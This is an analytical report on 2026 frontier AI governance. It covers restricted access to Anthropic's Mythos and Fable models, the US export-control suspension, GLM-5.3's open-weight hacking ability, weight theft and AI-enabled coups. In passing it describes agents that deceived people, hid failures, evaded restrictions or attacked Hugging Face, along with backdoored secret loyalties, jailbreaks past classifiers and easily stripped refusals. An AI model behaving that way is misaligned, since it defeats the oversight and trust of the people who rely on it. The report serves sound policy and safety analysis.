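On this evidence, the first AGI will most likely be closed. If its developer sold access to it immediately and recent trends continued, an open model might match it about six months later. If the developer kept it private and used it to speed up its own research, catching up could take much longer, and by then the developer would have something better. Someone would also have to be willing to publish an AGI that they could sell instead.

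## Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

If the first AGI is closed, its developer will choose who can use it, and a government may overrule that choice. Both happened in 2026 with Anthropic's models. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations it had picked, because the model was very good at breaking into software. In June, it took Claude Fable 5 offline worldwide for about 18 days after the US government barred foreigners from using it. An AGI in the usual broad sense would have these hacking skills and many others, so its developer would face the same decisions.

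### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April together with a programme for sharing it, Project Glasswing. Anthropic claimed in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the flaws that let attackers into software. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It found another flaw in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times.

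Anthropic chose partners whose software many people depend on. The eleven outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. They could search code for flaws, test finished programs without seeing the source code, and stage practice attacks on their own systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free usage.

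On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on that partner alone could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. These criteria are sensible, but they favour large organisations. A water company with 40,000 customers would be a low priority, and would have to rely on its software supplier being included.

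Most European authorities had to wait for access to Mythos. When Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in April, only Germany's said it had opened talks with Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The German agency had not been able to test the model, but Britain's AI Security Institute had. Antena 3's *Băncile europene ar putea primi acces la Mythos* reported that European banks were still waiting after several American banks had access, and that the president of Germany's central bank asked for all institutions to get it. Anthropic later offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos* adds that the two sides still had to settle how much access Anthropic would get to EU systems through the model.

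### The 10,000 vulnerabilities

According to Anthropic's progress update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity by 22 May. Outsiders can't check this total, because the partners have good reason to hide flaws they haven't fixed.

A separate scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects better shows how reliable the model's findings are. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 flaws as high or critical. Security firms, with some help from Anthropic, examined 1,752 of them and found that 91% were real, but only 62% were as severe as the model had rated them. If the partners' count of 10,000 had relied on the model's ratings alone, the true number might be nearer 6,200. But many partners had probably checked their findings. Cloudflare, for instance, counted only 400 of its 2,000 bugs as high or critical.

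Fixing the flaws took much longer than finding them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Several maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, said they couldn't keep up, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. More patches were coming, since the reports were recent, but an attacker can still exploit a flaw that its maintainer knows about but hasn't fixed.

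### How Fable 5 went offline

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos to the general public. A week later it released Fable 5. This was the same model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but with added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had gone from calling existing safeguards insufficient to selling a public version. Anthropic must have been close to finishing the safeguards on 2 June, since government and private testers spent weeks attacking them before the launch.

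| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few vetted partners |
| By 12 June | The US government learns that Amazon researchers have found a way around Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. in Washington | Anthropic receives an order from the Commerce Department to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, and disables both for everyone that night |
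| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the order |
| 23 June | The company Legion Legaltech sues the government |
| 26 June | The government lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The government's ban applied only to foreigners, but Fortune (2026) reported that it included those inside the United States, even Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality, so customers in the United States and abroad lost Fable 5 on the same night, though they could still use older Claude models. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some of the first Glasswing partners, such as Cisco and the security company Dragos, kept Mythos Preview, while ENISA lost its access.

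Amazon's finding reportedly reached Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent through Amazon's chief executive (Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*). The government and Anthropic then described it very differently. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the technique enabled "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (quoted in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique essentially meant asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor, already known flaws.

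Anthropic later tested other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. If this is right, the suspension took almost nothing away from attackers. However, Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

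Some people suspected that a grudge against Anthropic was behind the new order. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. But a grudge can't be the whole explanation, because the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

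### Whether using a model is an export

US export law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, through an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. According to Just Security, the department has often used these letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Rozenshtein believes this was the first time the department had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

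Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds two main problems with the order. The department cited a rule about military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from everywhere. It is also unclear whether using a model counts as an export. Under the export rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. Giving a French engineer Fable 5's weights would probably count, but a French student in Boston who asks the model to plan a birthday party receives text, not the weights.

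The government's best reply is that foreigners could use the answers to distil the model, which would give them some of the technology. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing this to a company giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program without its source code. The rules don't treat that as an export, even though a skilled programmer could laboriously reconstruct some of the code.

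Rozenshtein, who wrote before Bloomberg published the order, was more sympathetic. He suggested that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might be controlled technology. That could justify blocking those answers, but not preventing the student from planning her party, unless Fable 5's filters were too weak to distinguish between the two. He also noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law didn't clearly cover it. The government dropped its order a week after Legion Legaltech sued.

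### The terms of return

When service resumed, the government first allowed more than 100 US companies and institutions to use Mythos 5, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners when Fable 5 returned worldwide.

According to 9to5Mac, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence because it had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future releases. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised officials early access to models that matter for national security, along with staff and computing power to test them. It did not say what would happen if officials disliked the results. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online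 after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the government could still turn the models off again, which would worry investors as Anthropic prepared to go public.

Anthropic has limited access to its most dangerous capabilities to vetted users, as OpenAI does with Astra. By November, only approved cybersecurity and life-science organisations could use its newest unrestricted model, Mythos 5.2.

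### The case for closed control

The suspension of Fable 5 is good evidence that a developer can withdraw a closed model, since Anthropic turned it off for everyone within hours. Anthropic was also able to fix the fault for everyone at once, with a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though the classifier also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. If Anthropic had published the weights, thousands of people would have had to install the fix on their own copies, and an attacker wouldn't have installed it.

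A developer can also watch for misuse. Anthropic records how customers use its Mythos models and keeps the records for 30 days by default, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A hacker who splits an attack into fifty innocent-looking requests might get each one past a filter, but a month of records could reveal the pattern. A hospital may not want another company storing its patients' data, so Anthropic is developing a way to run the checks on data stored in the customer's own systems.

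Withholding Mythos Preview also gave defenders about nine weeks before the public release of Fable 5, and longer before the August release of GLM-5.3, a downloadable model with strong hacking ability. How much this helped depends on how fast programmers fix flaws. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in the software a country relies on, and programmers can fix 50 a week. After nine weeks they have fixed 450, and attackers can still use the other 550. Hiring twice as many programmers would fix as many flaws as doubling the delay, without making ordinary customers wait longer for the model.

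### Exclusion and secrecy

These advantages depend on trusting whoever controls access. In April, Anthropic decided which countries could study a model that might be used to attack them. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Politico he was deeply concerned that companies, not regulators, were making such decisions. In June, a regulator made the decision instead, and cut off all foreigners' access without notice in a confidential letter.

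China may do something similar. According to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, its Ministry of Commerce proposed in October to ban the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, and "world-leading" language models could also face limits on use abroad. If the United States and China both kept their best models at home, most of the world would have only weaker ones.

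The 18 days without Fable 5 were mostly an inconvenience, because people could switch to another model. Losing access to an AGI would be much worse. An insurer in Portugal that had replaced 300 of its 400 claims handlers with a foreign AGI might be unable to pay most claims until access was restored. If the insurer had a downloaded copy on its own servers, or on those of a Portuguese hosting company, that copy would keep working whatever the US government decided.

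Outsiders also struggle to check what a closed developer or a government tells them. Users had to choose between Sacks's account of the jailbreak and Anthropic's. Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. That is better evidence than Anthropic's own opinion, especially since the center belongs to the department that issued the order. But outside researchers can't repeat the tests unless they are given access. Developers could solve much of this problem by giving more independent testers access, without publishing any weights.

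### Seizing power with AI

The most serious objection to closed control is that a small group could use an AGI to take over a country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought made this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who wants to seize power today needs the help of thousands of soldiers, police officers and officials, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems can do their jobs, the plotters need far fewer people.

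That step would require AI much more capable than today's, and robots for some of the work. It could happen with open weights too, because a downloaded model could replace a soldier or a tax official just as well as a closed one.

Davidson and colleagues describe three dangers. One is that a head of state or a company's leader could have AI systems built to obey only them. Open weights don't prevent this and might make it easier. A president's staff can download a model and fine-tune it to obey the president, and no developer can veto the plan. A closed developer can at least refuse, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon, although the president may find another developer who agrees.

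Another danger is a secret loyalty. Someone inside an AI company could train a model to serve them while it behaves normally in tests, and then wait until the army and the banks depend on it. Closed weights make this easier to hide, since fewer people can examine the model, but even when the weights are published, nobody can yet reliably detect a hidden loyalty by looking at them. Anthropic researchers showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that standard safety training can fail to remove a hidden behaviour even when researchers know it is there. The training data would be more useful to an investigator, but developers of open-weight models rarely publish it. A popular downloadable model could also carry a secret loyalty into more places than a closed one.

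Exclusive access is the danger that does depend on closed weights. A few executives or officials might have an AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning and designing weapons, and use it before others can catch up. If an equally good model were available for download at about the same time, and not six months after a coup, their opponents could use it to strengthen their defences. Even then, the plotters might have 10,000 times as many chips.

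Exclusive access can also end without anyone publishing the weights. If several companies have equally good closed models, or if the courts, the legislature and independent auditors can use the same model as the president, no single group has the advantage. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing capabilities in roughly this way. Sharing would be safer than publishing the weights if the model could also help terrorists, but it works only if the company or government admits that the model exists.

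### Stolen weights

A model stays closed only if nobody steals its weights. Kimi K3's weights would fit on a portable drive, as would those of a closed model of similar size. The research institute RAND described five levels of protection in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), based on which attackers a developer could probably stop. A developer at level 1 can stop amateurs, and one at level 3 can stop organised criminals and most disloyal employees. Only level 5 is meant to withstand the most capable states when they make a theft their top priority.

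The Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic are at level 3 or just below it. Hindustan Times also covered the report in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026). Reuters couldn't verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. If the report is correct, a determined state could probably steal the weights of either company's best model.

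Such a theft might be more dangerous than publication. The developer loses control of the model either way, but after a theft, defenders don't have copies and might not know that the thief has one.

To protect model weights better, a company has to let fewer employees access them and limit how much data can leave its servers. If it allows only 10 gigabytes a day to leave, a thief needs about five months to send out 1,500 gigabytes. These limits also slow down the company's own researchers, and they can't stop distillation. Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese companies of using distillation against American frontier models.

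### Who should hold the most capable systems

People who accept that the most capable systems should stay closed still disagree about who should control them. The main proposals are private companies under outside audit, a single project run by a national government, and a project shared by many countries.

| | Audited companies | National project | International project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on access | Each company, within the law | The government | Member states |
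| Main check on abuse | Auditors, courts and rival companies | Courts and the legislature, if they know enough | The other member states |
| Security against theft | Currently doubtful against states | Potentially the strongest | Depends on the least careful member |
| Users abroad | Customers, unless a government intervenes | Probably allies first | Members first |

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, has called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems, according to Daily Sabah. Such access could reveal dangerous models that a company hasn't released. But an auditor who can only write reports can't stop a company determined to go ahead, so the law would have to let someone act on the findings. Every auditor with access to the weights could also leak them. Competition between companies makes exclusive access less likely, but it also encourages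 them to rush.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected the US government to be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. A government could guard the weights as it guards military secrets, and a single American project would end the race between American companies, though not the race with China. The main disadvantage is that the same leader would control both the army and the best AI, with no rival American company to act as a check. The Fable 5 order also makes this option less appealing to other countries, since the government excluded even close allies.

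An international project could prevent any leader from using the system alone. For example, five countries could each hold part of a digital key and require three parts to start a large training run. The difficulty is getting the strongest countries to join and give up their own projects. In 1946 the United States proposed putting nuclear technology under an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. If the United States or China stayed out of an international AGI project, the project would be one more competitor in the race.

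Audited companies are probably the least bad of the three for now, provided that several of them stay close to the frontier and the auditors can delay a release. If one company pulls far ahead, its rivals provide much less protection, and the case for a shared project becomes much stronger. The government's powers need limits too. Anthropic and Rozenshtein both want a law that sets standards and a clear process for blocking a model, so that officials can't exclude a whole country's users with a confidential letter.

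## GLM-5.3, a downloadable model with strong hacking ability

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 because the model was so good at turning software flaws into attacks. By early September, Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, so anyone could download a model that did this almost as well in some tests. The effect on public safety depends on what attackers could already do and on whether defenders gain as much from the model as attackers do.

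### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws, and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safety controls. Selected security companies could try the model in controlled settings during that time. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* adds that Z.ai planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users through a "trusted access" programme.

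This sounds like OpenAI's arrangement for GPT-6 Astra, but visitors to Z.ai's download page, *GLM-5.3*, can download the weights without asking for approval. According to CNA, Z.ai added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training comes with the weights. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model once it was published.

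Reports disagree about GLM-5.3's licence, probably because Z.ai published two models. The smaller one, GLM-5.3-Flash, has the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence with almost no conditions. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* mentions this licence for a model with 320 billion weights, which is the size of Flash. The full model has 753 billion weights, and Z.ai's download page lists its licence only as "other". noze's *GLM-5.3* found that the full model's licence follows the MIT licence almost word for word but adds a required security review by Z.ai for companies that sell access to models and have revenue above $10 billion. This condition affects far fewer companies than Moonshot's $20 million threshold for Kimi K3, and neither would stop a criminal from using the models.

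Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* points out that attackers would need a lot of computing power to run the full model at a useful speed. It takes up about 750 gigabytes at one byte per weight, roughly half as much as K3. Most amateurs with a laptop couldn't run it, but a ransomware gang could afford the hardware. Flash needs less than half as much memory as the full model.

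### What the tests found

In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai calls the model's hacking ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. Xataka's *Z.ai entrenó GLM-5.3 para programar mejor* notes that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities, so only the size of the improvement was a surprise. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes every gain to the later stages of training. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so another company with enough chips and skill could have tried similar training on it.

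The model card includes results for three hacking tests. The last column is headed "Fable 5" in the model card, but CNA gives the same figures for Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without the cyber safeguards.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering a flaw from a description (CyberGym) | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| Progress towards a full attack (ExploitBench) | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
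| Attacks completed within six hours, out of 869 (ExploitGym) | 39 | 70 | 130 | 247 |

In CyberGym, the model gets a program's code and a description of a flaw, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. The other two tests involve exploits, which are working attacks built on a flaw. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. A model gets partial credit for each stage it completes on the way to running its own commands on the target computer.

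GLM-5.3 was only slightly better than K3 at triggering flaws but much better at turning them into attacks. Nobody had independently verified Z.ai's figures at launch. However, NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to, scored K3 at 32%, apparently on the same ExploitBench test. That matches Z.ai's figure for K3, which is some reason to trust the company's other ExploitBench results.

Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the model significantly increased the hacking ability available to malicious actors. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) gives the main results. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On a private Anthropic benchmark, it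 took full control of a program in 4% of 100 tasks. Tom's Hardware reports 6% for Mythos Preview on this benchmark and zero for both K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

With numbers this small, chance could easily explain why Mythos Preview did better. We also can't tell from the count of 50 how many different flaws the model can exploit. It could have exploited five flaws ten times each or 25 flaws twice each, and an attacker would much rather have 25 exploits than five.

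Anthropic also had security researchers work with the models. In one session, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another test, the Flash version built an attack from public information about two known flaws, one in Chrome. This took eight hours of computing, 20 minutes of a person's attention, and $20.40. These results don't show that a beginner could do the same, because an expert knows which flaw to choose and when the model has gone wrong.

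Fasano and colleagues also found that GLM-5.3's refusals were cheap to remove.

Anthropic had something to gain from an alarming result, because it competes with Z.ai, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and had restricted its own model on the grounds that such abilities were dangerous. But two other organisations also found that GLM-5.3 was the best at hacking of the open-weight models they had tested. One was the security company Irregular, which tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once and refused none. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, though the tests weren't identical.

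Irregular also asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model drew on its memory of the original code, so it could spot the flaw partly by noticing what had changed. Closed models do this too. The problem affects many hacking tests, because a test based on well-known code may overstate how well a model would find flaws in code it has never seen. Remembered attacks are still a threat when a company hasn't fixed a known flaw, because they work just as well as new ones.

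In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, but estimated it was about four months behind the leading US systems. CAISI used four benchmarks, and ilsoftware.it's *Anthropic* lists scores of 40.4%, 9.4% and 7.7% on three of them. The 9.4% is for ExploitGym, where Z.ai's figures work out to 12% with a two-hour limit and 15% with a six-hour limit. Different time limits or software could explain the difference.

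The descriptions "close to Mythos" and "four months behind" are consistent. Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos, which it had announced in April, four months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. By September, both Anthropic and OpenAI had stronger models.

### What the release adds to the danger

Even if a downloadable model can help criminals, we still need to know how much harm its release would add. This is its marginal risk. In 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a method for estimating it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. It has six steps:

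1. Name a specific threat, including who would attack whom and how.
2. Estimate how much of this harm happens without the open model.
3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence of what the open model adds, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Suppose a gang breaks into 30 companies a year with existing tools. A new model would let it break into 50, but some companies also use the model to improve their security, which reduces the number to 40. The model's marginal risk is the additional ten companies a year. It would be a mistake to blame the model for all 40, or to ignore the additional ten because the gang was already a threat.

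A reasonable threat to examine for GLM-5.3 is a ransomware gang that attacks companies through newly announced software flaws. When a software maker releases a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw, then attack customers who haven't installed the fix yet.

Gangs did this before GLM-5.3. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already find many of the bugs that models like Mythos find, without using those models. Attackers have also misused closed models, although the developer can catch them and close their accounts. They could already download GLM-5.2 and K3, which are also capable, and run them in private, so the risk that GLM-5.3 adds comes from its greater skill.

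Existing defences include security updates, backups, and software that monitors a network for strange behaviour. Most of these work the same way whether a person or a machine wrote the attack.

There is fairly good evidence that GLM-5.3 is better at hacking than K3. Its ExploitBench score is 22 percentage points higher, and it succeeded a few times on Anthropic's private benchmark, where K3 never did. Speed and price may matter even more. Suppose a company takes 14 days to install an update, and a skilled criminal needs ten days to build an attack from it. The company is exposed for four days. If a model can build the attack in eight hours, that rises to almost 14 days. To limit its exposure to four days again, the company would have to install updates within about four days of their release.

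Many companies could do that, but it is harder for a hospital with equipment it can't restart during operations. Lawfare argues that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on their desk. It recommends tightening security across government and industry, and calls keeping such models away from criminals "an unwinnable battle". Lawfare is right that better security is necessary whatever any one developer does. But even if stronger models will eventually reach everyone, a delay is useful because it gives the hospital more time to replace its equipment.

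The biggest uncertainty is who can really use the model. A state with its own team of hackers gains little, and a beginner may not know what to do with a working exploit. Groups in between probably gain the most. Security researcher Joshua Saxe made a related argument about the previous model in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. He wrote that no single task limits most of the criminal economy, but that private AI agents could help with many tasks at once. A gang member could supervise a team of agents as they break into a network and spread through it. Tests of single exploits would not measure most of that benefit.

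The result also depends on what would have happened if Z.ai had kept the weights private. If another company would have published an equally good model in November, Z.ai's release gave attackers about three extra months, but if that would have taken two years, the effect was much larger. The shorter period seems more likely because open-weight models were improving quickly in 2026. On this evidence, GLM-5.3's marginal risk is moderate. The same method would give a higher estimate for a model that let small groups do something they couldn't do at all before.

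### Whether defenders gain as much

Z.ai argued that publishing the model would help defenders, writing that an open world "must also have an open shield". CNA reports that Z.ai wanted small security teams and open-source developers to have good tools too, without relying on a few closed providers. The company offered to scan open-source projects for flaws.

The best evidence that Z.ai's models help defenders is the company's own count. Z.ai and several Chinese security teams used the models to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, a total reached after experts checked the results and removed duplicates. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* describes 1,097 of them as medium to high severity, while Axios describes more than 1,000 as critical or high. If the first description is right, many would be less urgent because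 they are only of medium severity.

These results show that the models can help defenders, but not that defenders needed the weights, since a closed model could have produced the same list of flaws. Z.ai found the flaws before it published GLM-5.3's weights, by working with selected teams, much as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing.

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company needed to work out what they had done. According to Axios, Hugging Face said that US frontier models refused to help because of their guardrails, so it used the downloadable model GLM-5.2 instead. Xataka adds that Hugging Face ran the model on its own infrastructure. An investigator has to show a model the attacker's commands, which a filter can misclassify as a request for help with an attack. A company may also not want to send details of a break-in to an outside AI provider, especially if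 that provider's model caused it.

Trusted access could have solved part of this problem if Hugging Face had already been an approved user. But a company doesn't always know in advance that it will need help, and it can't wait a week for approval while it is under attack. It can use a downloaded model without anyone's approval.

Attackers and defenders who use the same model will tend to find the same flaws, which can favour the defender. Suppose a company's software has 40 flaws and GLM-5.3 can find 30 of them. If the company runs the model first and fixes all 30, an attacker using GLM-5.3 will have trouble finding the other ten. If the company never runs it, the attacker can use any of the 30 to break in. The release therefore helps organisations that maintain their software well and hurts those that don't.

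The main weakness of this defence is that it is slow. When Z.ai made its announcement, only 53 of its 2,436 findings were public. The rest were under embargo while Z.ai notified the affected projects, so many were probably still unfixed. Open-source maintainers were already struggling with the reports from Project Glasswing, and Z.ai's reports added to their work, so two weeks of delay can't have helped them much.

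GLM-5.3's strengths may also favour attackers. Compared with K3, it improved much more at building attacks than at triggering known flaws. This probably helps attackers most, since they can't do much without a working attack, and defenders can fix a flaw without one. A working attack is still useful to a defender who has 500 reports and time to fix 20, because it shows which flaws are dangerous.

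This evidence supports the claim that open models help defenders who can act quickly on what the models find, but not the broader claim that open models generally help defenders at least as much as they help attackers. Defenders who can act quickly could get much of the same help from a closed model, provided that its developer gave them access and its filters didn't block their work.

Defenders would be in a worse position in biology. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that biological attacks favour the attacker because a germ spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it, develop a treatment and vaccinate enormous numbers of people. He was more hopeful about hacking, where he thought defenders could keep up if they invested enough. A software company can send a fix to a billion computers overnight, far faster than anyone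 could distribute a vaccine.

Amodei also has a commercial interest in keeping powerful models closed, but his argument doesn't depend on it. One reply to the argument is that a biological attacker needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill, and can't download any of these. Governments can make an attack harder by screening orders for synthetic DNA. These obstacles make an attack less likely, but no easier to stop once it has begun. An AGI in the usual broad sense would be good at biology as well as hacking, so a developer couldn't rely on the relatively encouraging evidence from software to justify publishing one.

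### The search for real attacks

Nobody appears to have publicly traced a real attack to GLM-5.3, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because a careful gang could have been using the model since September without anyone noticing. OpenAI and Anthropic can search their records when they suspect a hacker has used their models, but Z.ai has no records of what people do with private copies. Investigators usually find the commands an attacker ran, and these rarely show which model wrote them.

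Attackers are experimenting with AI. In August, researchers at the company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported. That was before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, so the attack can't have used them. The report doesn't name the model, which may have been a closed one, since open-source agent software can run on closed models.

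Some of the best-documented AI break-ins of 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face, involved closed models inside the companies that built them. The Straits Times reports that Reuters identified at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents based on Chinese models deceived people, hid failures or tried to get around restrictions, but there was no evidence that any of the agents had escaped their operators' control. This difference may be partly because OpenAI and Anthropic investigated and disclosed their own incidents. A small company that lost control of a downloaded model might never find out, or might not tell anyone.

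### Safeguards that could survive publication

People who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, as NIST (2026) warned in July, so researchers have been trying to build safeguards that are harder to remove.

One approach is to give a finished model more training so that later fine-tuning does not restore dangerous abilities. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues tried this in 2024 and reported that their safeguards survived thousands of fine-tuning steps. Later that year, Qi, Wei and colleagues showed that modest changes to the fine-tuning could defeat such safeguards.

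Another approach is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts related to biological threats from the training data and then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, and the models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. The researchers then fine-tuned the models, as an attacker might, on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted learning the dangerous material for more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards added after training.

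This result is promising but has limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, so an attacker who had the right documents could supply them. The models were also less than a hundredth the size of GLM-5.3, and a much larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from related subjects. Developers also have to choose filtering before training begins, so they can't use it to fix an existing model.

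Filtering training data would be even harder to use against hacking. A developer can leave out papers on making biological viruses more infectious and still have an excellent programming assistant, but leaving out everything about how software breaks would make the assistant bad at finding and fixing bugs, which is much of what programmers want it for. GLM-5.3's hacking ability grew as Z.ai trained it on long programming tasks, and a company that wants to sell a good programming assistant is unlikely to give up that training.

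Even the biological filtering might not help much with an AGI. If the system could learn as efficiently as a person, as Chollet's definition requires, someone with a private copy could use textbooks to teach it the missing material.

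## The 2026 dispute in Washington over open weights

A developer that publishes a model like GLM-5.3 decides for everyone else whether the benefits are worth the risks, unless a government intervenes. In July 2026, after Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, US officials considered measures that would have kept American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, but four months later they had not restricted any. The dispute forced companies and officials to say which rules they would accept, and similar rules could one day determine whether anyone may publish an AGI.

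### The proposed ban

On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models. Officials had already considered several ways to do this in 2025:

- The Commerce Department could put Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist.
- Security agencies could publish a warning to put American companies off using the models.
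- An executive order could let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.
- New supply-chain rules could target Chinese open-source models.

Colleagues who feared that regulation would slow innovation stopped all four. By July 2026 some of those colleagues had left the White House, and K3 had made Chinese models much harder to ignore. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling American models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible. Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that it seemed certain some Chinese companies would end up on the Entity List.

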